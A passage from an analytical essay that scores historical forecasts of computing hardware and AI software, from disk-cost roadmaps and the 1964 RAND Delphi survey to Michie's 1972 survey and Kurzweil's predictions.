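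Flooding in Thailand in 2011 damaged the disk industry, but it can't fully explain the slowdown, which starts in 2010 in a graph in DSHR's Blog (2016), by the storage engineer David Rosenthal. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost had the old trend continued, an E of about −0.85 after only four years. Manufacturers still expected a recovery. Their 2015 roadmap, which Rosenthal discusses in another post on DSHR's Blog (2016), projected a return to 30% a year, with two new recording methods shipping in 2021. In 2020 the trade press was still waiting for one of them, which heats the disk with a laser while writing.

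Forecasts of entirely new kinds of hardware have a poor record too. Bubble memory and optical computers are well-known disappointments, and Moore's CCD memories failed when they were nearly ready to sell. Kryder and Kim were sensibly sceptical of such forecasts. They examined 13 possible replacements for disks, including holographic and carbon nanotube memory, and thought most wouldn't be competitive by 2020. They chose two as the best candidates, but noted that even these would struggle to match disks on cost.

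They were less successful with flash memory, the kind used in phones. They expected it to reach its technical limits before 2020, but manufacturers got around the limits by stacking memory cells in layers, and were soon planning chips with more than 100 layers. A SanDisk executive then made the opposite mistake and said flash would "very soon" be cheaper than disks. About eight years later the industry was still planning larger disks and expecting to sell more of them. The Register also mentions a magazine article that predicted small hard disks would replace flash in phones and cameras, though flash ended up replacing the disks.

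Both growth factors are available for five of the trend forecasts so far:

| Forecast | Period | Predicted growth | Actual growth | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, made in 1965 | 1965–1975 | 1,000-fold | 500-fold | −0.3 |
| Components per chip, made in 1975 | 1975–1985 | Up to 180-fold | About 57-fold | −0.5 |
| Chip density, 1994 roadmap's pace | 1995–2001 | 4-fold | 8-fold | 0.3 |
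| Processor price-performance, made in 1995 | 1995–2006 | 37-fold | 150-fold | 0.6 |
| Clock speed, made in 2001 | 2001–2010 | 6.8-fold | 2.3-fold | −0.5 |

Davies and Hazen were too pessimistic about hardware in the 1970s, and forecasts in the 1990s were also too low. Moore was slightly too optimistic in both projections, and the 2000s forecasts of clock speeds and disks were much too optimistic. The difference seems to come mostly from how people treated limits. Davies, Hazen and the 1994 roadmap teams allowed for a slowdown that didn't come. Gelsinger and Kryder knew about possible obstacles but expected engineers to get past them, an expectation that had usually been right for thirty years. Because this collection is small and people tend to remember forecasts that failed badly, it is better evidence about the direction of errors than about their usual size.

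### How well simple extrapolation works

A more systematic test would apply one rule to many technologies and count every result. Farmer and Lafond did this with their 53 technologies, which range from transistors and disks to chemicals and beer. Their rule is to take the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the last few years and assume that it will continue. If a forecaster uses m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the error is

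error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the shocks in those τ years)

where μ is the true average change and μ̂ is the forecaster's estimate. A wrong rate does more damage every year, so the first term grows with the horizon as well as the second. The expected squared error is then

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Using more past data reduces the τ²/m term, but even unlimited data leaves K²τ. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, the expected error in units of the estimated K is larger, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) when squared.

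To test this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts as if from each past year, using only the five most recent yearly changes. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted well at nearly all horizons.

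Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the rule predicted, although fewer technologies had long enough records to check. Simple extrapolation therefore doesn't produce the low hardware forecasts that the folk claim describes, and if anything its forecasts are too high.

This result calls for caution, partly because only a handful of the 53 technologies are computing hardware. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would stall, so real extrapolations would probably have been somewhat more overoptimistic than the test suggests.

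Their formula also helps to show which of the earlier misses were surprising. For transistors, K is 0.24. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, a forecast that uses five years of data to look eleven years ahead will typically miss by about a factor of six, in either direction. Coffee missed by a factor of four. His forecast was about processors, not single transistors, but an error of that size is ordinary and is little evidence of bias. For disks, K is 0.32, and a forecast based on twenty years of data typically misses by a factor of about 2.5 after four years. The actual miss was a factor of seven, which is more than two standard deviations and suggests that the trend had changed.

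Forecasts of the most famous hardware trends had some of the largest errors. This is unsurprising given Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies with faster average improvement also deviated more from their average rate each year. Disk costs fell about 44% a year and solar panel costs about 10%, and the yearly deviations for disks were about twice as large.

Wright's law, a more elaborate rule, predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced rather than from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with extrapolating cost over time, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. When a technology departs from its trend, both methods usually miss the change.

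Expert judgement isn't clearly better. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Those forecasts were consistently too optimistic about hardware, though the hardware was not for computing.

### Chip price-performance in 2025 and 2026

The older projections can also be compared with recent AI chips. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the GB300 from 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016. That is an improvement of about 49% a year.

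Bell and Gray's cautious forecast from 1997 required growth of only 16% a year after 2010, or a 3.8-fold improvement over the same nine years. The actual figure is about ten times higher, so E is 1.0. The trend they declined to extend, 60% a year, would have given a 69-fold improvement, for an E of −0.3. The 2001 roadmap called for the cost of a transistor to fall by 29% a year. If that had continued to 2025 and performance had kept pace with the number of transistors, the improvement would have been 22-fold, for an E of 0.2. Extending either trend would have been much more accurate than assuming a sharp slowdown.

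This comparison makes hardware progress look somewhat faster than it was, because AI chips do a narrow kind of arithmetic very efficiently and the earlier forecasters were thinking of general-purpose computers. The result also depends on when the forecasts are scored. In early 2024, Epoch AI's figures for AI chips as a whole were hardly rising, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that Bell and Gray's caution was justified.

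## What experts expected programs to do before deep learning

Discussions of old software forecasts usually rely on quotations from a few famous researchers, and people tend to repeat the forecasts that turned out worst. Panels and surveys are better evidence because they include experts whom nobody quotes.

### The RAND Delphi survey

In 1963 and 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a Delphi survey at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly on military questions. In a Delphi survey, experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Gordon (2016) explains in *The Delphi Method* that RAND's researchers wanted to avoid the problems of ordinary committees, where the loudest speaker may win and people are reluctant to drop opinions they have stated in front of colleagues. Respondents therefore answered in writing and didn't know who else was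 taking part.

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

Respondents began by suggesting developments that might happen within 50 years. They then estimated how likely each development was in various future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each respondent gave the development an even chance of happening, and took the median of these years as the panel's forecast. In later rounds, Gordon and Helmer told the panel where opinion had settled, asked respondents with unusual answers for their reasons, and shared those reasons with everyone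 else.

The automation panel was small, and its membership changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer's figures imply that 26 people took part, but 11 of them filled in only one questionnaire and just four filled in all of them. The first round had 10 responses and the last had 19, so the forecasts could have changed because new people joined, even if nobody changed their mind. Opinions converged less on automation than on science, space or weapons.

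Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. One respondent complained that people who agreed completely about the technology could give very different dates because they read the question differently. For example, it is hard to know what would count as a computer "with motivation by education", one of the automation items.

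### What the automation panel expected

The final list had 25 items, ordered by median date. Gordon and Helmer printed exact medians for a few of them and showed the rest on a chart, but because the list is in order, the medians of the items in between must fall between the printed dates. The panel expected air traffic controllers to be tracking all aircraft by 1974, and automatic decision-making to be widely used for industrial and national planning by 1979. Between those dates, it expected automatic searches for legal information, language translation with correct grammar, and office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce.

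The panel expected household robots and the automated interpretation of medical symptoms to arrive between 1979 and 1990. Its median forecast for a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests was 1990. It expected automatic driving on special highways, and newspapers sent electronically to homes and printed there, to arrive between 1990 and 2010.

The IQ item became a showpiece for the method. Helmer (1967) reports in *Analysis of the Future* that the first estimates ran from 1975 to 2100. By the end, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2000, and Helmer thought convincing arguments had probably caused the change. But the question had also changed. It originally asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, which is much harder than scoring high on an IQ test. Comparing the early and final estimates therefore can't show how far the experts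 persuaded each other.

The third-round median was 1995, and most respondents thought the machine was at least 20 years away. A minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Gordon and Helmer passed this argument on before the final round, in which the median fell to 1990. The argument may have persuaded some respondents, but Gordon and Helmer had also clarified the question again, and four more people had answered it. It was a bad argument in any case, because programs remained poor at recognising ordinary objects in photographs until deep learning, almost 30 years after the date the minority had in mind.

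Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasts gave "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 as an example of a prediction that nobody could score. That phrase comes from Gordon and Helmer's summary of what the panels expected. The question the panels answered for this item was much more precise. It described a machine that could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. A program that was good only at IQ tests would have qualified.

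### How the panel's forecasts turned out

In later reviews of the panels' forecasts, Gordon listed automated translation and centralised data banks among those that were on target, and Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, also counted translation as a prediction that came true. Both were generous about translation, because neither compared the predicted dates with the actual ones. A forecast for the 1970s isn't accurate just because translators work well in 2020.

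To calculate the ratio of actual to predicted wait, we need a date for each outcome, and some of the dates are debatable. Lawyers could search the full text of court decisions from a terminal when Lexis went on sale in 1973. For translation with correct grammar, a reasonable date is 2016, when Google Translate began using neural networks and became much more fluent. By about 1995, newspapers were putting articles on the web, and readers could print them at home. No program could read the questions on an IQ test and score above 150 before the large language models of the 2020s. Air traffic controllers still couldn't track all aircraft in 2014, when a Malaysian airliner disappeared.

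| Item | Panel's median | Outcome used | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic search for legal information | 1974–1979 | 1973 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | 2016 | 3.5–5.2 |
| Tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | After 2014 | At least 5.0 |
| Score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | After 2020 | At least 2.2 |
| Newspapers printed at home | 1990–2010 | About 1995 | 0.7–1.2 |

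Legal search and translation make the most useful comparison, because the same panel expected them at about the same time. Legal search arrived slightly early, while good translation took several times as long as the panel expected. Finding every court decision that contains a certain phrase takes a fairly simple program. The difficult part is typing in the decisions, storing them and connecting lawyers' offices to the computer. Translation needs little equipment by comparison, but the program has to work out which meaning of a word the writer intended. We would expect this pattern if the folk claim were true. The forecast-type view can't easily explain it, because both forecasts were milestones.

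The order of the list gives similar evidence and depends less on exact dates. The panel expected a machine with an IQ above 150 before newspapers arrived electronically at home, but the newspapers came first by about 30 years.

Aircraft tracking doesn't fit the pattern, since it depends mostly on radar, radio and satellites. Whether the forecast was right depends largely on what the panel meant by "all". Controllers in rich countries could follow most airliners over land by the 1970s, so the panel was roughly right if it meant only those flights. A network may reach most of its users quickly, while the last few per cent take decades or are never reached.

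The result for translation depends just as much on the wording of the question. The science panel was asked about automated language translators, with no mention of grammar, and its median forecast fell between 1971 and 1975. The US Air Force was using a program to produce rough translations from Russian by 1970. If that counts, the ratio is below 0.9 and the experts were slightly too pessimistic. The panels seem to have predicted reasonably well when a crude program would exist, but poorly how long it would take to make it good.

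Medical interpretation has the same problem. In the mid-1970s, an experimental Stanford program called MYCIN could suggest diagnoses and treatments for some bacterial infections, which would give a ratio below 0.8. No program could discuss almost any patient's symptoms until the language models of the 2020s, which would give a ratio above 2. Some respondents had been sceptical about this item, arguing that certain symptoms are hard to express as numbers and that doctors would have to keep revising the program's judgements because bacteria and viruses adapt.

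The errors on the harder software items were also larger than the experts thought likely. Respondents to some of the questionnaires gave a year by which they were 90% confident of a development, as well as the year at which its chances were even. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away. For the IQ machine, that rule gives

1964 + 1.8 × (1990 − 1964) ≈ 2011

and the machine still didn't exist by then. One miss of this size could be bad luck, but the translation forecast missed its equivalent date by at least 25 years.

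A survey of this kind can also leave out a major hardware development that one of its experts has thought of. The second automation questionnaire included pocket-sized personal computers and a permanent phone number for each individual, but neither is among the 25 items in the final results. Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee that people would own computers, whereas someone on this panel did foresee it, but the idea was dropped when the questions were narrowed down. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they had dropped some questions on which opinions varied widely because they seemed relatively unimportant.

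### Forecasts about other hardware

The other RAND panels mostly weren't too pessimistic about machines, which counts against the folk claim as a general truth about hardware. The science panel's median forecast for controlled fusion power was 1986. No power station runs on fusion yet, so the ratio is at least 2.8, which is worse than the minimum for the IQ machine. Gordon and Helmer's summary for 2000 also included a landing on Mars, effective control of regional weather and commercial flights by ballistic rocket.

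The space panel did much better over short periods. Its median forecast for a crewed Moon landing was between 1968 and 1970, and the landing took place in 1969. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space experts agreed closely about the next 15 years and attributed this to the firm timetable they were working to. NASA had a budget, a deadline and a plan for the Moon landing, but nobody had a comparable plan for Mars.

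Whether anyone knows how to do a project may therefore matter more than whether it is hardware or software. Engineers in 1964 could have described most of the parts of a legal search service or a Moon rocket, but they couldn't have described a working fusion reactor or a program that translates well. If so, the folk claim looks true of computing because computer hardware mostly improved by known methods, while many of the best-known software goals required discoveries. The claim would fail for hardware that also requires discoveries, as it did for fusion.

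Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, later sorted many of these forecasts by how certain they were. He considered it virtually certain that automated translation would help people communicate by 2000, and very probable that highly intelligent machines would collaborate with scientists and engineers. He gave fully automatic highways only a good chance. His confidence about translation is surprising, because a year earlier an American advisory committee had concluded that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. But Helmer was also overconfident about hardware and social habits. He was equally certain that there would be a permanent colony on the Moon, that people everywhere would have portable video telephones and that cash would nearly disappear.

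His forecast about intelligent collaborators resembles the one Donald Michie gave in an interview, though Helmer allowed much more time. If we count it as fulfilled in 2025, it took 58 years instead of 33, a ratio of about 1.8. That is better than the panel's IQ forecast, even though helping with research would seem to require more ability than passing a written test. Large ratios are harder to get over longer horizons, so the comparison may overstate Helmer's advantage over the panel.

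### Simon, Minsky and Good

In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took four times as long as Simon expected. The music prediction can't be scored the same way, because critics disagree about human composers too.

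Progress in chess, too, depended on hardware as well as software. Deep Blue relied on special chips that examined huge numbers of positions, and no computer of 1967 could have done anything similar. Part of Simon's error was therefore about how much hardware the task needed. But if he had expected a program to play well by choosing its moves more cleverly, with little computation, his underlying mistake was still about software. Hardware and software errors are hard to separate for any achievement that more computation can make easier.

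Muehlhauser tracked down many of the original sources and found two likely reasons for the early optimism. Some researchers believed that the principles behind great chess playing would also explain all intelligent behaviour. Many also expected to learn how people think within a few years and then program a machine to do the same. Both beliefs made machine intelligence look much closer than it was, but had little to do with how fast programs were improving.

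Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate the predictions. One of the most familiar is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep many jobs because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. He expected people to do best in rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in services where customers want to meet a person. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

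The context makes Simon's forecast look only somewhat better. Comparative advantage explains who does a job that both people and machines could do. Even if machines could do every job, people could stay employed because the machines would be more valuable elsewhere. Simon's remarks about employment are therefore consistent with the ordinary reading of his famous sentence, and on that reading he was badly wrong about 1980. His list of work that would be relatively hard to automate was much better. It included earth-moving and other manual work on uneven ground, which has proved harder to automate than much office work.

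Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, has a stronger complaint about a forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article, by Brad Darrach, was unreliable in other ways. It misspelled the name of its subject, the Stanford robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the Moon alone for months when it could barely get along a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

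Minsky later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977. Minsky may have remembered correctly, but he and McCarthy may also have come to this view only after growing more cautious. Nobody disputes that Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast expired in 1997. The *Life* quotation should be left out of the record, but Minsky's 1967 forecast was still not a cautious one.

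The mathematician I. J. Good is quoted less often, though he gave more dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could take over the hardest problems in science. By 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would probably arrive before the end of the century. In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

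Good's central date therefore became about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970. He thought the machines were further away in 1970 than he had in 1959, which suggests that he had become aware of more difficulties than researchers had solved. Part of the change may come from his definition, since an ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding target than a useful artificial brain. He is one of the few early forecasters who published enough dates to show how his views changed.

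Even writers who seemed cautious sometimes repeated optimistic estimates. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider argued for close partnerships between people and computers rather than fully independent machines. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance on their own by 1980. Licklider allowed about five years for developing the partnership and 15 years for using it before AI took over, but added that the 15 might be "10 or 500". His middle estimate was bold, but the range was so wide that his article can be used to support almost any account of what people believed at the time.

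### The 1972 survey of computer scientists

In 1972, Donald Michie asked a wider group of 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Oscar Firschein and colleagues published the results in a more readable form the following year.

| Expected wait | Implied date | Share of answers |
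|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

Almost three-quarters of the experts in Michie's sample thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, and the largest group put it more than 50 years away. Most of them didn't share the timetable of Simon and Minsky, two leaders of the field. So the usual story that early AI researchers all expected success within a generation is wrong, at least for 1972.

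The 27% were clearly too optimistic. Their ratio is at least 2.65 even if the best AI systems of 2025 have reached adult human intelligence. In that case, the 42% were right and most of the middle group were somewhat early. If AI hasn't reached that level yet, none of the 42% have been proved wrong. In either case, the median answer of between 20 and 50 years was too early, but by much less than the famous predictions.

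This is a milder version of the folk claim about software. The typical expert was too optimistic, but a substantial minority had no measurable error. We can conclude less from the survey because respondents don't seem to have been asked how confident they were, and because the top category had no upper limit, so someone who expected AI in 60 years gave the same answer as someone who expected it in 600.

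By the time of Michie's survey in 1972, researchers had seen several disappointments, including the committee's verdict on translation in 1966 and a 1969 book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits. Funding had fallen in both areas. A survey in 1960 might have found much more optimism, but Muehlhauser knows of none before Michie's and none between Michie's and 2005. The best evidence for the earlier years is still remarks by individuals.

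Those collections aren't very representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known set came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many people were sceptical in the early years, but people who don't expect something to happen rarely publish a date for it. Counting published predictions therefore makes almost any field look more optimistic than its members were.

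### After the early optimism

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level AI arriving within a few decades, partly because they remembered how wrong the field's founders had been. Historians disagree about whether the following years were a slump. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973, while Nils Nilsson calls roughly 1975 to 1985 the boom times of AI. Both accounts can be right, because funding was moving from general problem-solving to programs for particular jobs.

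Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One helped staff at Digital Equipment configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about products like these, so a forecaster could be too optimistic about the market for expert systems but quite pessimistic about machines that think like people.

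Some people still made ambitious promises. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American companies formed a research consortium in response. The project ended without producing the kind of machines its planners had described. But by then many older researchers were warning younger ones not to promise too much, so the software half of the folk claim fits the leaders of the 1950s and 1960s much better than the whole field over the next two decades.

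## Forecast collections scored after the fact

Researchers can avoid relying on famous forecasts by grading every item on an old list. But graders usually check only whether something existed by the target date, so a forecast gets full marks even if the thing arrived decades earlier. Such grades can show that forecasters were too optimistic, but rarely that they were too pessimistic, as they are commonly said to be about hardware.

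### Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by 2000. The experts used a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 1 meant that the prediction was remarkable and had come true, a 2 that it was good and had come true, a 3 that the innovation might still happen, a 4 that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking.

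The judges worked independently, and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% of forecasts met that standard. The scale mixes up whether something happened with how impressive the prediction was, so one judge's 1 can offset another's 3. But this probably made little difference. The futurist Andy Hines graded the same list alone and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

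Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities of up to 83%, so the first 100 must have seemed even more likely.

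Forecasts in computing and communications did much better than the rest, with a pass rate of about 80%. Albright didn't separate hardware from software within computing. The table sorts four of the forecasts this way, but the sorting isn't Albright's, so other people might divide them differently.

| Forecast for 2000 | What it mainly required | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Equipment | Among the four best |
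| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Equipment | Among the four best |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Equipment and programs | Among the four best |
| Computers that help professionals with translation, literature searches, traffic control and similar work | Programs | Not among the four best |

Four forecasts are far too few to compare success rates, and only one is mainly about software. That forecast gets a single grade even though it combines several predictions with different outcomes. By 2000, researchers routinely searched the literature by computer, but machine translation was still poor. The 80% figure also rests on a small number of forecasts. The 100 forecasts were spread across nine fields, or about 11 per field, so changing one grade in a field of that size would move its score by about nine percentage points.

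Kahn and Wiener could have earned their high score for computing even if they greatly underestimated how fast hardware would improve. A forecast that businesses will use computers everywhere includes no estimate of how powerful the computers will be, so it passes easily if chips improve faster than anyone expected. Kay thinks that someone in 1966 who extended past rates of progress would have expected too much of materials, transport and drugs, and too little only of electronics.

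The four worst-rated forecasts were about two kinds of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defence. Missile defence needs software that is hard to write as well as missiles and radar, but the other three have little to do with software. Those three, like the RAND panels' forecast of fusion power, suggest that people can be very overoptimistic about physical technology when nobody yet knows how to make it work.

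### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti took their 81 forecasts from five sources from the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own areas of expertise. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any country had demonstrated a complete, tested system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 final grades were 0 or 1. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the graders who knew the subject best.

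| Category | Examples of forecasts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at visible targets | Laser weapons, guns that choose targets automatically | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at distant or hidden targets | Guided mortar rounds, automatic target recognition | 0.75 |
| Protection | Missile defence, uniforms that resist chemical agents | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | Unmanned tanks, fuel-cell vehicles | 0.66 |
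| Cyber and electronic warfare | Computer viruses, microwave weapons | 0.94 |
| Sensing | Radar that sees through foliage, helmet cameras | 0.95 |
| Command and control | A shared digital picture of the battlefield | 0.81 |

Kott and Perconti put the first four categories in a "physical" group of 43 forecasts, which averaged 0.65, and the last three in an "informational" group of 38, which averaged 0.87. They used a chi-squared test to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Counting half-true forecasts as correct gives 30 correct out of 43 in the physical group and 36 out of 38 in the informational group (P = 0.0044). Counting them as wrong gives 27 and 32 (P = 0.035).

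Both values probably overstate how certain the result is. The test assumes that the forecasts are independent, but several of the command-and-control forecasts describe the same shared map, its updates or commanders' access to it, so they would all tend to pass if the map worked. Kott and Perconti also seem to have formed the two groups after comparing the averages in the table, although Albright's result had given them a reason to expect this division.

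Both groups mix hardware and software, so the gap between them doesn't show that software forecasts are more accurate than hardware forecasts, which would be roughly the opposite of the folk claim. Of the eight forecasts in cyber and electronic warfare, only three are about programs or online attacks, and the rest are about jammers, pulse weapons and similar devices. The sensing category had the highest score, and nearly everything in it is equipment. The physical group includes guns and munitions that find their own targets, which depend heavily on software.

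A better description might be that forecasts about electronics did well and forecasts about engines, armour and energy weapons did worse. This would also fit Albright's result. This distinction matters for the folk claim because "hardware" can mean either a radar or a tank.

Disagreement between the sources accounts for part of the physical group's low score. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected aircraft to shoot each other down with lasers. Two sources disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most two of these four forecasts can be right. Without them, the physical group's average would be between 0.67 and 0.72, so they explain only a little of the gap.

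The list contains one clear example of pessimism about electronics. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield, but long before 2020 soldiers were watching live video from drones on portable screens. Most of the other electronics forecasts are only that some device will exist, so they can be too pessimistic only if their dates are too late.

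Kott and Perconti's decision not to count technologies that nobody predicted has a similar effect. If the forecasters missed more new developments in electronics than in armour, their electronics forecasts could still score higher, so the comparison doesn't show which field surprised people more.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They are useful here because one person forecast both hardware and software over the same periods.

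Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies predictions about AI, organised assessments of both sets. The predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong split the later predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to grade each from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of the 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades and 24 graded every statement. They gave 3,078 grades in total, of which about 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false".

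These totals don't separate hardware from software either, and the best and worst grades don't help much to distinguish them. The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all of them about virtual presence, such as three-dimensional images of callers projected through glasses and a convincing artificial sense of touch. Those would require new devices as well as new programs. The two statements with the best grades were that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political issue, so they weren't really technology forecasts.

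Individual predictions are more informative. The next table lists four of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, chosen because he gave a figure or because critics argued about them, so they can't show how often he was right. For stacked chips, the outcome is the approximate date by which most new flash memory had its cells in layers. For translation, it is the year Samsung built live call translation into its leading phones.

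| Prediction for 2009 | Mainly about | Outcome used | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second | Hardware | 2008 | 0.9 |
| Three-dimensional chips are common | Hardware | About 2018 | 1.9 |
| People commonly use phones that translate speech | Software | 2024 | 2.5 |
| People dictate most of the text they write | Software | Not by 2026 | At least 2.7 |

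The software predictions were further off, which fits the folk claim. But the speed prediction was correct only if we count the graphics card, since ordinary processors of the time were much slower. The translation result depends on how we read "commonly". Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, admits that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009 but points out that several phone apps were available by December. If those count, the ratio is about 1.

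Kurzweil's main hardware prediction for 2019 was that $4,000 in 1999 dollars (about $6,100 in 2019) would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. In 2019, a good $400 graphics card could do nearly 10 trillion ordinary operations per second, so even spending the whole sum on cards would have bought only about 150 trillion. The forecast was more than 130 times too high, and E is about −2.1. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, it was still more than 20 times too high.

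The error came from assuming that growth would speed up. Kurzweil expected calculations per dollar to rise 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, which meant more than doubling every year. Doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, would have produced a rise of about 100-fold and a 2019 forecast of 400 trillion calculations per second. That forecast would have fallen between the actual figures for ordinary and less precise arithmetic.

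Luu traces this assumption to a curve that Kurzweil fitted to a graph of computing progress. The graph included one very old point from before silicon chips, which made recent growth appear to accelerate. Chips had also briefly improved faster than usual as manufacturers raced to beat the industry roadmap. Luu recalls that undergraduates were already learning that smaller transistors would soon stop giving the usual speed gains. The industry's forecast of 28.8 GHz processors by 2016 suggests that this view wasn't universal, though that forecast didn't assume accelerating growth.

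This fits poorly with both the folk claim and the forecast-type view. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil argues that price-performance is predictable even though nobody can say which company or technical standard will win. That is close to the forecast-type view, but the 2019 figure was a price-performance forecast and was badly wrong. A defender of the view could fairly reply that Kurzweil added an acceleration to the measured trend instead of just extending it.

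### Why Kurzweil's own score was higher

Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. His success rate is 86% if the first two groups count as correct. Volunteers thought only about half of his predictions for that year were right, and Luu, who checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, put the accuracy at 7%. Luu's list differed from the other two, but differences between the lists are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

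Part of the gap comes from deciding how widespread a technology has to be for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and counted this as correct because a few military and commercial products existed. That is a fair reading, since he hadn't said such displays would be common. The same reading is harder to defend for three-dimensional chips, which he had said would be common. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) describes them as a niche product and cites a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

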